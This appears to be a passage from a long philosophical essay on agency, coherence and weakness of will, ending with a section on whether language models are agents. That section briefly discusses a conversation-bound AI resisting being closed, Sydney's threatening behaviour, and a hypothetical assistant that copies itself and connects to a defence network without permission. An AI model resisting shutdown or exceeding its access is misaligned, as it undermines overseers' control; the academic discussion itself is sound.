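Korsgaard takes the principles from Immanuel Kant. The hypothetical imperative is to take the means to one's ends, and following it makes people effective. People become autonomous, or self-governing, by following the categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow.

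Her example of failure is a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window attracts him, but before he can find it he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without a drink, but his head hurts too much to study.

Jeremy has a reason for each step but accomplishes nothing. Bratman would call him a poor planner. Korsgaard thinks the problem is more basic, because Jeremy is hardly in charge of what he does. In her view, taking the means to one's ends is part of what makes someone an agent, so it isn't a rule that a fully formed agent can choose to ignore.

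But Jeremy did go for a walk. If only unified people can act, it seems he did nothing that evening and nobody could blame him for it. Immoral action would also be impossible, because someone who broke the categorical imperative wouldn't be acting. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* lists explaining how irrational and immoral action are possible among Korsgaard's three main tasks, and finds her idea of an agent's unity problematic.

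Korsgaard answers that action can be defective. A house exists to provide shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. Similarly, a bad action does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. This is more plausible than denying that Jeremy acted, but it is a weaker claim, because it implies that incoherent people are worse agents rather than non-agents.

Korsgaard also distinguishes unity from persistence. She borrows Plato's tyrant, who organises his whole life around one obsession. He might pursue it with perfect consistency for decades, yet she ranks him below Jeremy because the obsession governs him. Many readers will find it easier to believe that the tyrant is immoral than that he is poorly unified.

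### Acting against one's own judgement

Weakness of will is a good test of these theories. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone judges that, all things considered, it would be best not to eat a piece of cake because it is bad for her health, but she eats it anyway. Eating it is plainly an action, because she does it for a reason, that the cake is delicious, and nobody forces her. It is also incoherent, because it goes against her own judgement.

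Davidson explained in 1970 why such cases are puzzling. Each of these claims seems true:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either intentionally.
2. If she judges that A is better than B, she wants to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes do B intentionally while judging that A would be better, all things considered.

The first two claims imply that people always do what they judge better, and the third denies it.

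Davidson's solution distinguishes conditional judgements, which concern what given evidence or reasons support, from unconditional ones. A forecaster can accept both that a falling barometer makes rain likely and that a red sky in the evening makes it unlikely. These statements don't contradict each other, because each concerns only what one piece of evidence supports, and accepting them doesn't commit her to predicting rain or dry weather. Similarly, the woman can judge that her reasons taken together favour refusing the cake, and that its taste, considered alone, favours eating it. Neither judgement settles what to do. For that she needs an unconditional judgement that one option is better, a kind of judgement Davidson later identified with an intention.

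The woman bases her unconditional judgement on the taste alone, and eats. The first two claims are about unconditional judgements, so they remain true of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she concludes that eating is better, rather than merely failing to conclude that refusing is. Like the man who went back for the branch, she ignores what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to act on one's all-things-considered judgement. Her mistake resembles that of a forecaster who has seen the barometer but predicts dry weather because the sky is red.

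This explanation implies that the woman never concludes outright that she should refuse the cake. But many people would describe their own lapses differently. Someone at a party can decide definitely that she should go home, and then accept another drink without changing her mind. If this really happens, Davidson has explained only one kind of weakness of will.

Even so, the taste of the cake explains why the woman ate it, so the action is hers although it is incoherent.

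### Does coherence matter in itself?

The cake is bad for the woman's health whatever she thinks about it, so perhaps her mistake was eating it rather than being incoherent. Niko Kolodny has raised this kind of doubt since 2005, arguing that people have reasons to hold particular beliefs and intentions but no further reason to make them coherent.

A traveller intends to go to Cardiff but doesn't intend to apply for the visa she believes she needs. If the trip is worth the trouble, she should intend to apply. If it isn't, she should give up the trip. Either way, the facts about the trip already make one of her attitudes wrong. On this view, her incoherence is a reliable sign that she has made a mistake, but it isn't a further mistake.

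If adopting an end gave someone a strong reason to take the means, people could give themselves strong reasons to do terrible things just by adopting terrible ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jo, who has an end that requires killing Jay with a cleaver. Stephen Darwall avoids this consequence by treating coherence as a separate requirement that has no implications for what anyone has reason to do. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, takes a similar view. Jo must either intend the means she believes necessary or give up the end, but intending the end doesn't give her a reason to use the cleaver if the end isn't worth pursuing.

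Kolodny's explanation is least convincing when neither attitude is wrong by itself. Suppose going to Cardiff and staying at home would be equally good. The facts about the trip don't count against the traveller's intention to go or against her failure to apply, yet it still seems wrong to combine them. Kolodny could answer that an intention she won't carry out is pointless, but that answer relies on what intentions are for, which brings him close to Bratman's view.

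Other philosophers trace the fault to the traveller's beliefs. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something generally think they will do it, which is why a man sounds like he is joking when he says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. If the traveller thinks that she will go, that going requires applying, and that she won't apply, her beliefs are inconsistent. According to Millgram, Bratman replies that people can be wrong about their own intentions. If the traveller mistakenly thinks she intends to apply, her beliefs may be consistent, but her plan still won't get her to Cardiff.

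In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman later replied to Kolodny that people normally have a reason to govern their own lives, and therefore a reason to keep their intentions coherent on each occasion. While the traveller intends to go but won't apply, she has no settled position on the trip, so she isn't governing that part of her life.

Millgram doubts that people care so much about governing themselves. He takes the popularity of romance novels and thrillers as evidence that many people long to be swept away by passion or events, and he notes that people choose to have children, who make planning much harder. He also points to a battalion commander who carries out other people's orders. If the commander's plans are inconsistent, he seems to make the same mistake as someone with inconsistent plans for her own life, so the explanation should be the same. This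 is a good objection. Self-governance may give many people an additional reason to be coherent, but the purpose of plans better explains why the commander's incoherence is a mistake.

### Attitudes that don't survive inspection

Coherence could be important even if nobody had a reason to be coherent. Worsnip argues in *What is (in)coherence?* that coherence helps determine which attitudes people have. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one under full transparency. A person has full transparency when she consciously knows she has all the attitudes and isn't deceiving herself about them.

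In one of his examples, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her. You intend to be the one to tell her, and you know that this means calling her today. You might still fail to form an intention to call, perhaps because the call would be awkward and you avoid thinking about your intention and what it requires at the same time. But suppose you said that you fully intended to tell her, that you could do it only by calling today, and that you had no intention of calling. It would sound like a joke. If you meant it, we would conclude that you only wished to tell her. You can keep wishing for something after realizing that you won't do anything about it, which is part of what distinguishes a wish from an intention.

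An agent can be incoherent even though coherence helps define its attitudes. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, you can have an intention that clashes with your other attitudes, as long as you would resolve the clash if you saw it clearly.

The account also makes Davidson's view of interpretation more precise. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we can infer that he thinks there is beer in it. This inference assumes only that his attitudes fit together, not that they are wise, so we can make it even if he should be at his child support hearing instead.

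Worsnip recognises that weakness of will is a problem for his account. A woman can say "I really shouldn't be eating this" with her mouth full of cake, and nobody will doubt that she means it. Her attitudes seem to survive full transparency, so his account seems to imply that they are coherent. He answers that incoherence comes in degrees. Anyone who believes she ought to do something has some disposition to intend to do it, but the disposition is weak enough for something else to block it. It is more incoherent to believe a statement while believing that the evidence is against it, because that combination is much harder to sustain.

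This seems right about how the cases differ, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a disposition can be weak or blocked, a person who calmly lives with a contradiction might lack the disposition or might have it without showing it.

In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink objects that Worsnip's account can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts people as incoherent just for having a single attitude. The first problem could arise with someone who believes it is raining but has no beliefs about her own beliefs. Full transparency would give her a belief about her beliefs, so she can't be in this state and be fully aware of it. Worsnip later claimed only that his account provides a test for incoherence, not a definition of it.

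He takes no position on whether people have reasons to be coherent, so Kolodny could accept almost everything he says. An intention would still be partly defined by the pressure to take the means to what one intends, even if yielding to that pressure benefited nobody.

### Guided movement

All these accounts concern agents with intentions, and much of what animals do may not require any. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing something. Frankfurt saw the same contrast between a person raising her arm and her arm going up in a spasm. If spiders have no intentions, intention can't explain the difference.

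Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if the agent guides it, which means that the agent is ready to correct it if it goes off course. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the wheel or the pedals for a minute because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still driving because he would intervene if necessary. Guidance by some mechanism inside the body isn't enough, so the automatic adjustment of a person's pupils to light isn't something she does.

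*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's proposal as an alternative to theories that define action by its mental causes. Davidson himself described a case that is hard for such theories to explain. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. A suitable desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. According to Frankfurt, this is because he wasn't guiding his hands.

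One reply, suggested in the notes for *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, is that spiders may have intentions after all. The notes point to research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders, for example, take detours toward their prey even when they lose sight of it on the way, which looks a lot like following a plan.

That reply is less promising for Tyler Burge's examples. Burge argues that agency appears in organisms too simple to represent anything, such as a paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. The paramecium acts, in what he calls a primitive sense, because its swimming is coordinated behaviour of the whole organism and not just something that happens in one of its parts. The hard part is explaining what makes behaviour belong to the whole organism, especially one without a brain.

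Guided movement requires very little coherence. The spider must keep correcting its steps while it crosses a stone, but it can then turn back and cross again, all day. Jeremy, the cake eater and the woman with the torn tickets all easily meet this requirement. So if Frankfurt and Burge are right, nothing can lose its agency in this basic sense by having incoherent plans.

### Plans and axioms

The standards for plans also differ from the axioms of expected utility, and someone can meet either set without the other. Suppose the traveller ranks all outcomes, and all lotteries between them, as the axioms require, and puts Cardiff at the top. She intends to go but never applies for the visa. She still satisfies the axioms, because they concern how her preferences fit together and don't require her to act on them.

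An economist who defines preferences by choices would say that she evidently prefers to stay at home. That description makes her behaviour consistent, but it leaves out her intention and therefore her mistake.

The woman who can't compare nursing with playing the violin has the opposite profile. Her preferences violate completeness, but she can still decide to join the orchestra, turn down the nursing job, practise every morning and arrive on time for every rehearsal. Her decision settles which career she will pursue, but it needn't change her preferences. If someone asks her in ten years which career would have been better, she may still have no answer. Keeping to her plan also protects her from giving up the €100 bonus for nothing.

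Another difference is that the axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, so the traveller who changes course every Monday can satisfy them all year. Bratman's demand for stability addresses this failure. It has no counterpart among the four axioms and is closer to persistence.

The two sets of standards do have something in common, which Worsnip illustrates with a philosopher planning his Saturday. The philosopher would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can stay in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because choosing television seems callous. And he would rather watch television than work on the article, because he is tired. He can keep all three preferences as long as he thinks about one pair at a time. With all three options clearly in mind, he will feel pressure to change something,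 just as you would if you noticed that you weren't going to call your friend.

The same test gives a different result for some of the other axioms. The woman with two possible careers can be fully aware that she has no preference between them and feel no pressure to acquire one. Many people who violate independence in Allais's lotteries keep their preferences after someone has explained the conflict to them. By Worsnip's standard, this suggests that circular preferences are incoherent in a way that incomplete preferences, and perhaps the Allais preferences, are not.

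## One inconsistent agent or several consistent ones

People can keep inconsistent preferences for years if they only think about one pair of options at a time. Some philosophers, economists and psychologists explain such inconsistency by dividing the person into parts that are each consistent. On their view, the person seems inconsistent because different parts control what she does at different times, or because the parts compete. If so, an interpreter who can't find coherent beliefs and desires in the whole person might still find them in the parts.

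### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he used to hold that can't all be true: that Nassau Street, the main street of Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs formed separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street and another the direction of the railway. Both fragments contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and each fragment was consistent. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis didn't end up believing everything, because he never reasoned from all three beliefs at once. When he did, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east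 to south-west.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, observe that people can often use information for one purpose but not another. A phone book sorted by number contains the same listings as an ordinary one, but only the first lets you quickly find out whose number you have. Memory can work like this too. In their example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked where she lives, but he can't think of her name when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say he believes Beatrice lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo would instead describe his mind with a table of the information he can use in various situations.

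Two rows of the table may contain conflicting information. For example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She never hesitates, so she isn't unsure. The table specifies when each belief guides her, which distinguishes her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. Saying only that each witness believes both things would miss this difference.

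In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo turn this picture into a decision theory. A person has a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice, and she maximizes expected utility using whichever set applies. The witness could therefore be perfectly consistent within her choices at line-ups and within her choices with the artist.

Fragments might even be useful. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that creatures with senses like ours could hardly do without them, because our senses produce beliefs immediately and sometimes mislead us. Presumably a fragment can stop a false impression from spreading to all of a person's other beliefs. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) accepts that much remains open, including how to construct such models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who overlooks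 an easy checkmate despite knowing the rules and seeing the board. He thinks fragments are a promising way to describe this failure, but a crude simplification.

### Interests that compete

The psychiatrist George Ainslie applied a similar idea to desires. He started from evidence that people and animals value a delayed reward roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. In a simple version,

value now = size of reward / (1 + days of delay)

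Suppose a woman can have a takeaway worth 50 on Friday or a restaurant dinner worth 100 on the following Monday, but not both.

| When she compares them | Takeaway | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before Friday | 50 / 11 ≈ 4.5 | 100 / 14 ≈ 7.1 |
| On Friday | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 4 = 25 |

She plans to wait for the dinner, but on Friday she orders the takeaway. If she reduced the value of every reward by the same percentage for each day of delay, the ratio between the values of the dinner and the takeaway would stay the same, and she wouldn't change her mind.

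Ainslie describes people like her as containing rival interests, one in the quick reward and one in the later, larger reward. Ten days in advance, the long-term interest is stronger, so she might pay the restaurant a nonrefundable deposit then.

*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* calls it "unnecessarily metaphysical" to treat such interests as agents with their own utility functions. On this view, a single person wants different things on the two occasions because she faces different rewards and penalties. The fact that one formula produces both preferences supports this objection. The deposit doesn't show which view is right, because a single person who could predict her own behaviour would also pay it.

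Evolution could leave an animal with internal conflict, even though such conflict looks wasteful. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This can happen even when the system has a single purpose and natural selection acts only on the whole.

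An invented example shows how limits could have this effect. Suppose an animal has five needs, such as water and safety, and each can have ten levels of urgency. A brain that stored the best action for every combination would need 10⁵ = 100,000 entries. A smaller brain could have five parts, one for each need, with ten entries each, or 50 in total. The entries would determine how strongly each part pushes for its need, and the animal would follow the strongest push. The parts would often conflict, for instance when thirst draws the animal to a river with crocodiles, and sometimes the animal would follow the wrong one. But if it can't grow a brain with room for 100,000 entries, this may be the best design it can have.

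Competition may also help when parts of the brain have information that the rest lacks. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among competing systems. Each system has private information about how much its task requires.

### Votes and vetoes

Perfectly consistent parts can produce an inconsistent whole. Suppose the traveller has three parts, one that cares about fares, one about weather and one about museums, and they make each choice by majority vote.

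| Part | Ranking, best first | Cardiff or Bangkok? | Bangkok or Amsterdam? | Amsterdam or Cardiff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Weather | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | Bangkok | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Museums | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| Majority | | Cardiff, 2–1 | Bangkok, 2–1 | Amsterdam, 2–1 |

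The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785. It requires a particular pattern of disagreement, which occurs in only 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways that three parts can rank three cities. If the parts ranked the cities at random, the traveller would have circular preferences one time in 18, compared with one time in four if she tossed a coin for each pair of cities.

Now suppose that each part has a veto, so the traveller exchanges one ticket for another only if all three parts approve. If she has a ticket to Cardiff, the fares part vetoes both other cities. The weather part does the same if she has a ticket to Bangkok, and the museums part does so if she has one to Amsterdam. She keeps whichever ticket she has, so her preferences are incomplete. They can't be circular, because every exchange must be an improvement for every part, and no series of improvements can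 lead back to the ticket she started with.

*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which the subagents agree more. John likes pepperoni pizza best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni, since both prefer it, but one of them vetoes any trade between anchovy and either of the others. Wentworth once argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences is equivalent to a committee like this. He had financial markets in mind, where a trade needs the consent of everyone involved. He later came to think that the members would do better to sign a contract that completes the committee's preferences, but Thornley and Petersen dispute this.

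The traveller's three parts have the same rankings under both rules, but she goes round in circles under one rule and stays put under the other. We therefore can't explain much about an agent's behaviour by describing its parts unless we also describe how they reach a decision.

### Groups that overrule their members

Courts and companies certainly have parts that are agents, but is the whole an agent too? Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses three judges who must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the defendant to confess.

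| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first trial use inadmissible evidence? | yes | no | no | no |
| Did someone force the defendant to confess? | no | yes | no | no |
| Should the court order a retrial? | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views are not, because most of the judges support a retrial and most reject each possible ground for it. If the court voted only on the grounds and drew its conclusion from those votes, it would refuse the retrial, although two of the three judges think the law requires one. If it voted only on the retrial, it would order one without a ground that most of the judges accept.

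Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem if the rule accepts any consistent views members hold, counts all members equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Under any such rule, some combinations of views on connected questions like these will leave the group with gaps or contradictions. To be reliably consistent, the group must sometimes overrule the majority view on a question.

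According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued in a 2011 book that real groups protect their rationality as a group, as an agent would, even when that means endorsing things their members don't. If that is right, we can't work out what a court thinks about a question just by polling its judges on it, which is a good reason to treat the court as an agent in its own right.

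One objection is that this overlooks how members behave. Judge A wants a retrial and can see that a vote on the grounds will prevent it. If he pretends to believe that the confession was forced, that ground gets two votes and the court orders the retrial. An observer who thinks the court sincerely believes this will misunderstand the vote, because explaining it requires treating the judges as three agents. But the ruling may still guide the court's later decisions, and an observer who doesn't know about A's trick could then predict them by treating the court as one agent that holds its official view.

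### The model, the conversation and the character

Goldstein's argument that language models will have circular preferences doesn't apply within a single conversation, where a model can keep to its earlier answers. He therefore distinguishes the *agent of the model*, which would have the same beliefs and desires in every conversation, from the *agent of the context*, which would exist in only one. A single model could produce many agents of the context, depending on how it answered the first few questions. Goldstein compares this with Murray Shanahan and colleagues' view that a chatbot plays different characters in different conversations and has no fixed psychology behind them.

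The distinction affects what an AI system might do to protect its goals. If the goals belong to the model, closing one conversation and opening another has little effect on them. An agent that exists in only one conversation can't expect the agent in the next to share its goals, so it might resist the conversation being closed. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney became more unstable and threatening as conversations got longer, and Microsoft limited their length. Goldstein suggests that a model's preferences may settle during a long conversation, which would make it harder to exploit and perhaps harder to control.

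The experiments described earlier give some support to the idea that a single agent persists across a model's conversations. Although the models answered each question separately, Mazeika's team found few cycles in the largest models, and Graham's team found few contradictions in standard models. If every conversation created an agent with its own values, the answers should have varied more. However, the model that gave five incompatible accounts of who it was fits better with the idea of many characters.

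Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that either unit is stable enough to count as an agent. They argue that something is an agent only if observers can tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it again later, including in a new session, and describe it without contradiction. A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, and its answers vary with chance and with small changes in wording. Supplying a record of the conversation helps, but then anyone who edits the record also changes the apparent agent. These are good reasons not to rely on such a system, but the conditions seem too strict for agency itself. The travel agent who forgets everything overnight is still an agent every day.

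Lawyers may have to count AI agents even if philosophers disagree about how to do it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the group eventually connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. This could be the work of one agent, 18, or more. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law should look for stable units with coherent goals of their own, because a penalty deters only if it obstructs the goals of whatever is penalised. Such a unit need not match any one model, copy or conversation.

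They propose to create these units by having AIs act through a special kind of human-owned company that holds money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources. The proposal depends on AIs having goals steady enough that the threat of loss influences what they do. If they do, shared property could make a swarm of programs more coherent, much as rules and budgets make a firm more coherent.

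### How many parts?

If we can add as many parts to an agent as we like, we can make any behaviour look consistent. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study explanations in which each choice has to fit at least one of several rankings. If there are as many rankings as options, each ranking can put a different option first, and the ranking that puts the chosen option first explains the choice. One ranking fewer is always enough. The traveller's three cities therefore need only two rankings, since "Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam" explains two of her circular choices and "Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok" explains the third.

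Majority voting can also produce any pattern of choices between pairs, even when every voter is consistent. David McGarvey proved this in 1953, provided there are enough voters. Each pair needs two. To make X beat Y, one voter ranks X first, Y second and everything else below them, and the other ranks everything else in the opposite order, then X, then Y. They agree about X and Y and cancel out on every other pair. The choices of someone who decided by tossing coins could therefore be described as majority votes among consistent parts of that person.

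Elga and Rayo face the same problem in describing beliefs. If their table had a separate row for every situation, it would only list what the witness does. They answer that rows should be fine enough to capture as much of her behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. This is sensible, but people could still disagree about how fine the rows should be.

Evidence other than the choices would help show whether an agent has separate parts. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with damaged vision who can't say how a slot is tilted, or hold a card at the same angle, but who turns the card correctly when she posts it through the slot. The damage affected one use of the information and spared another, which is a much better reason to separate the two uses than the disagreement between her answers and movements. Similarly, if hunger changed the traveller's choices in exactly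 the cases where one supposed part was in control, that would be some evidence that the part exists.

A reason to expect several agents within a system, before seeing any inconsistency, would be another kind of evidence for them. *Selection processes for subagents* speculates that a brain might benefit from several agent-like modules working in parallel when it must act quickly and the best action depends on a hidden fact about its surroundings. So far this is a hypothesis about where to look for such modules.

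The parts are more likely to belong to one agent if information given to one part reaches the others, and if pointing out a conflict creates pressure to resolve it. Lewis revised his beliefs about Princeton when he noticed that they conflicted, whereas two residents with one map each could discover that they disagreed and go on disagreeing without either being inconsistent. The woman who orders the takeaway meets the first condition, since she remembers her plan on Friday, but she may see the conflict clearly and still order.

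Language models give a mixed result. A model can correct a contradiction within a conversation if the user points it out. But a fact mentioned in one conversation has no effect on another unless software passes it on. Two conversations with the same model are therefore like two people who had the same upbringing but have never met. The model's training might also be why it so often shows the same preferences in both.
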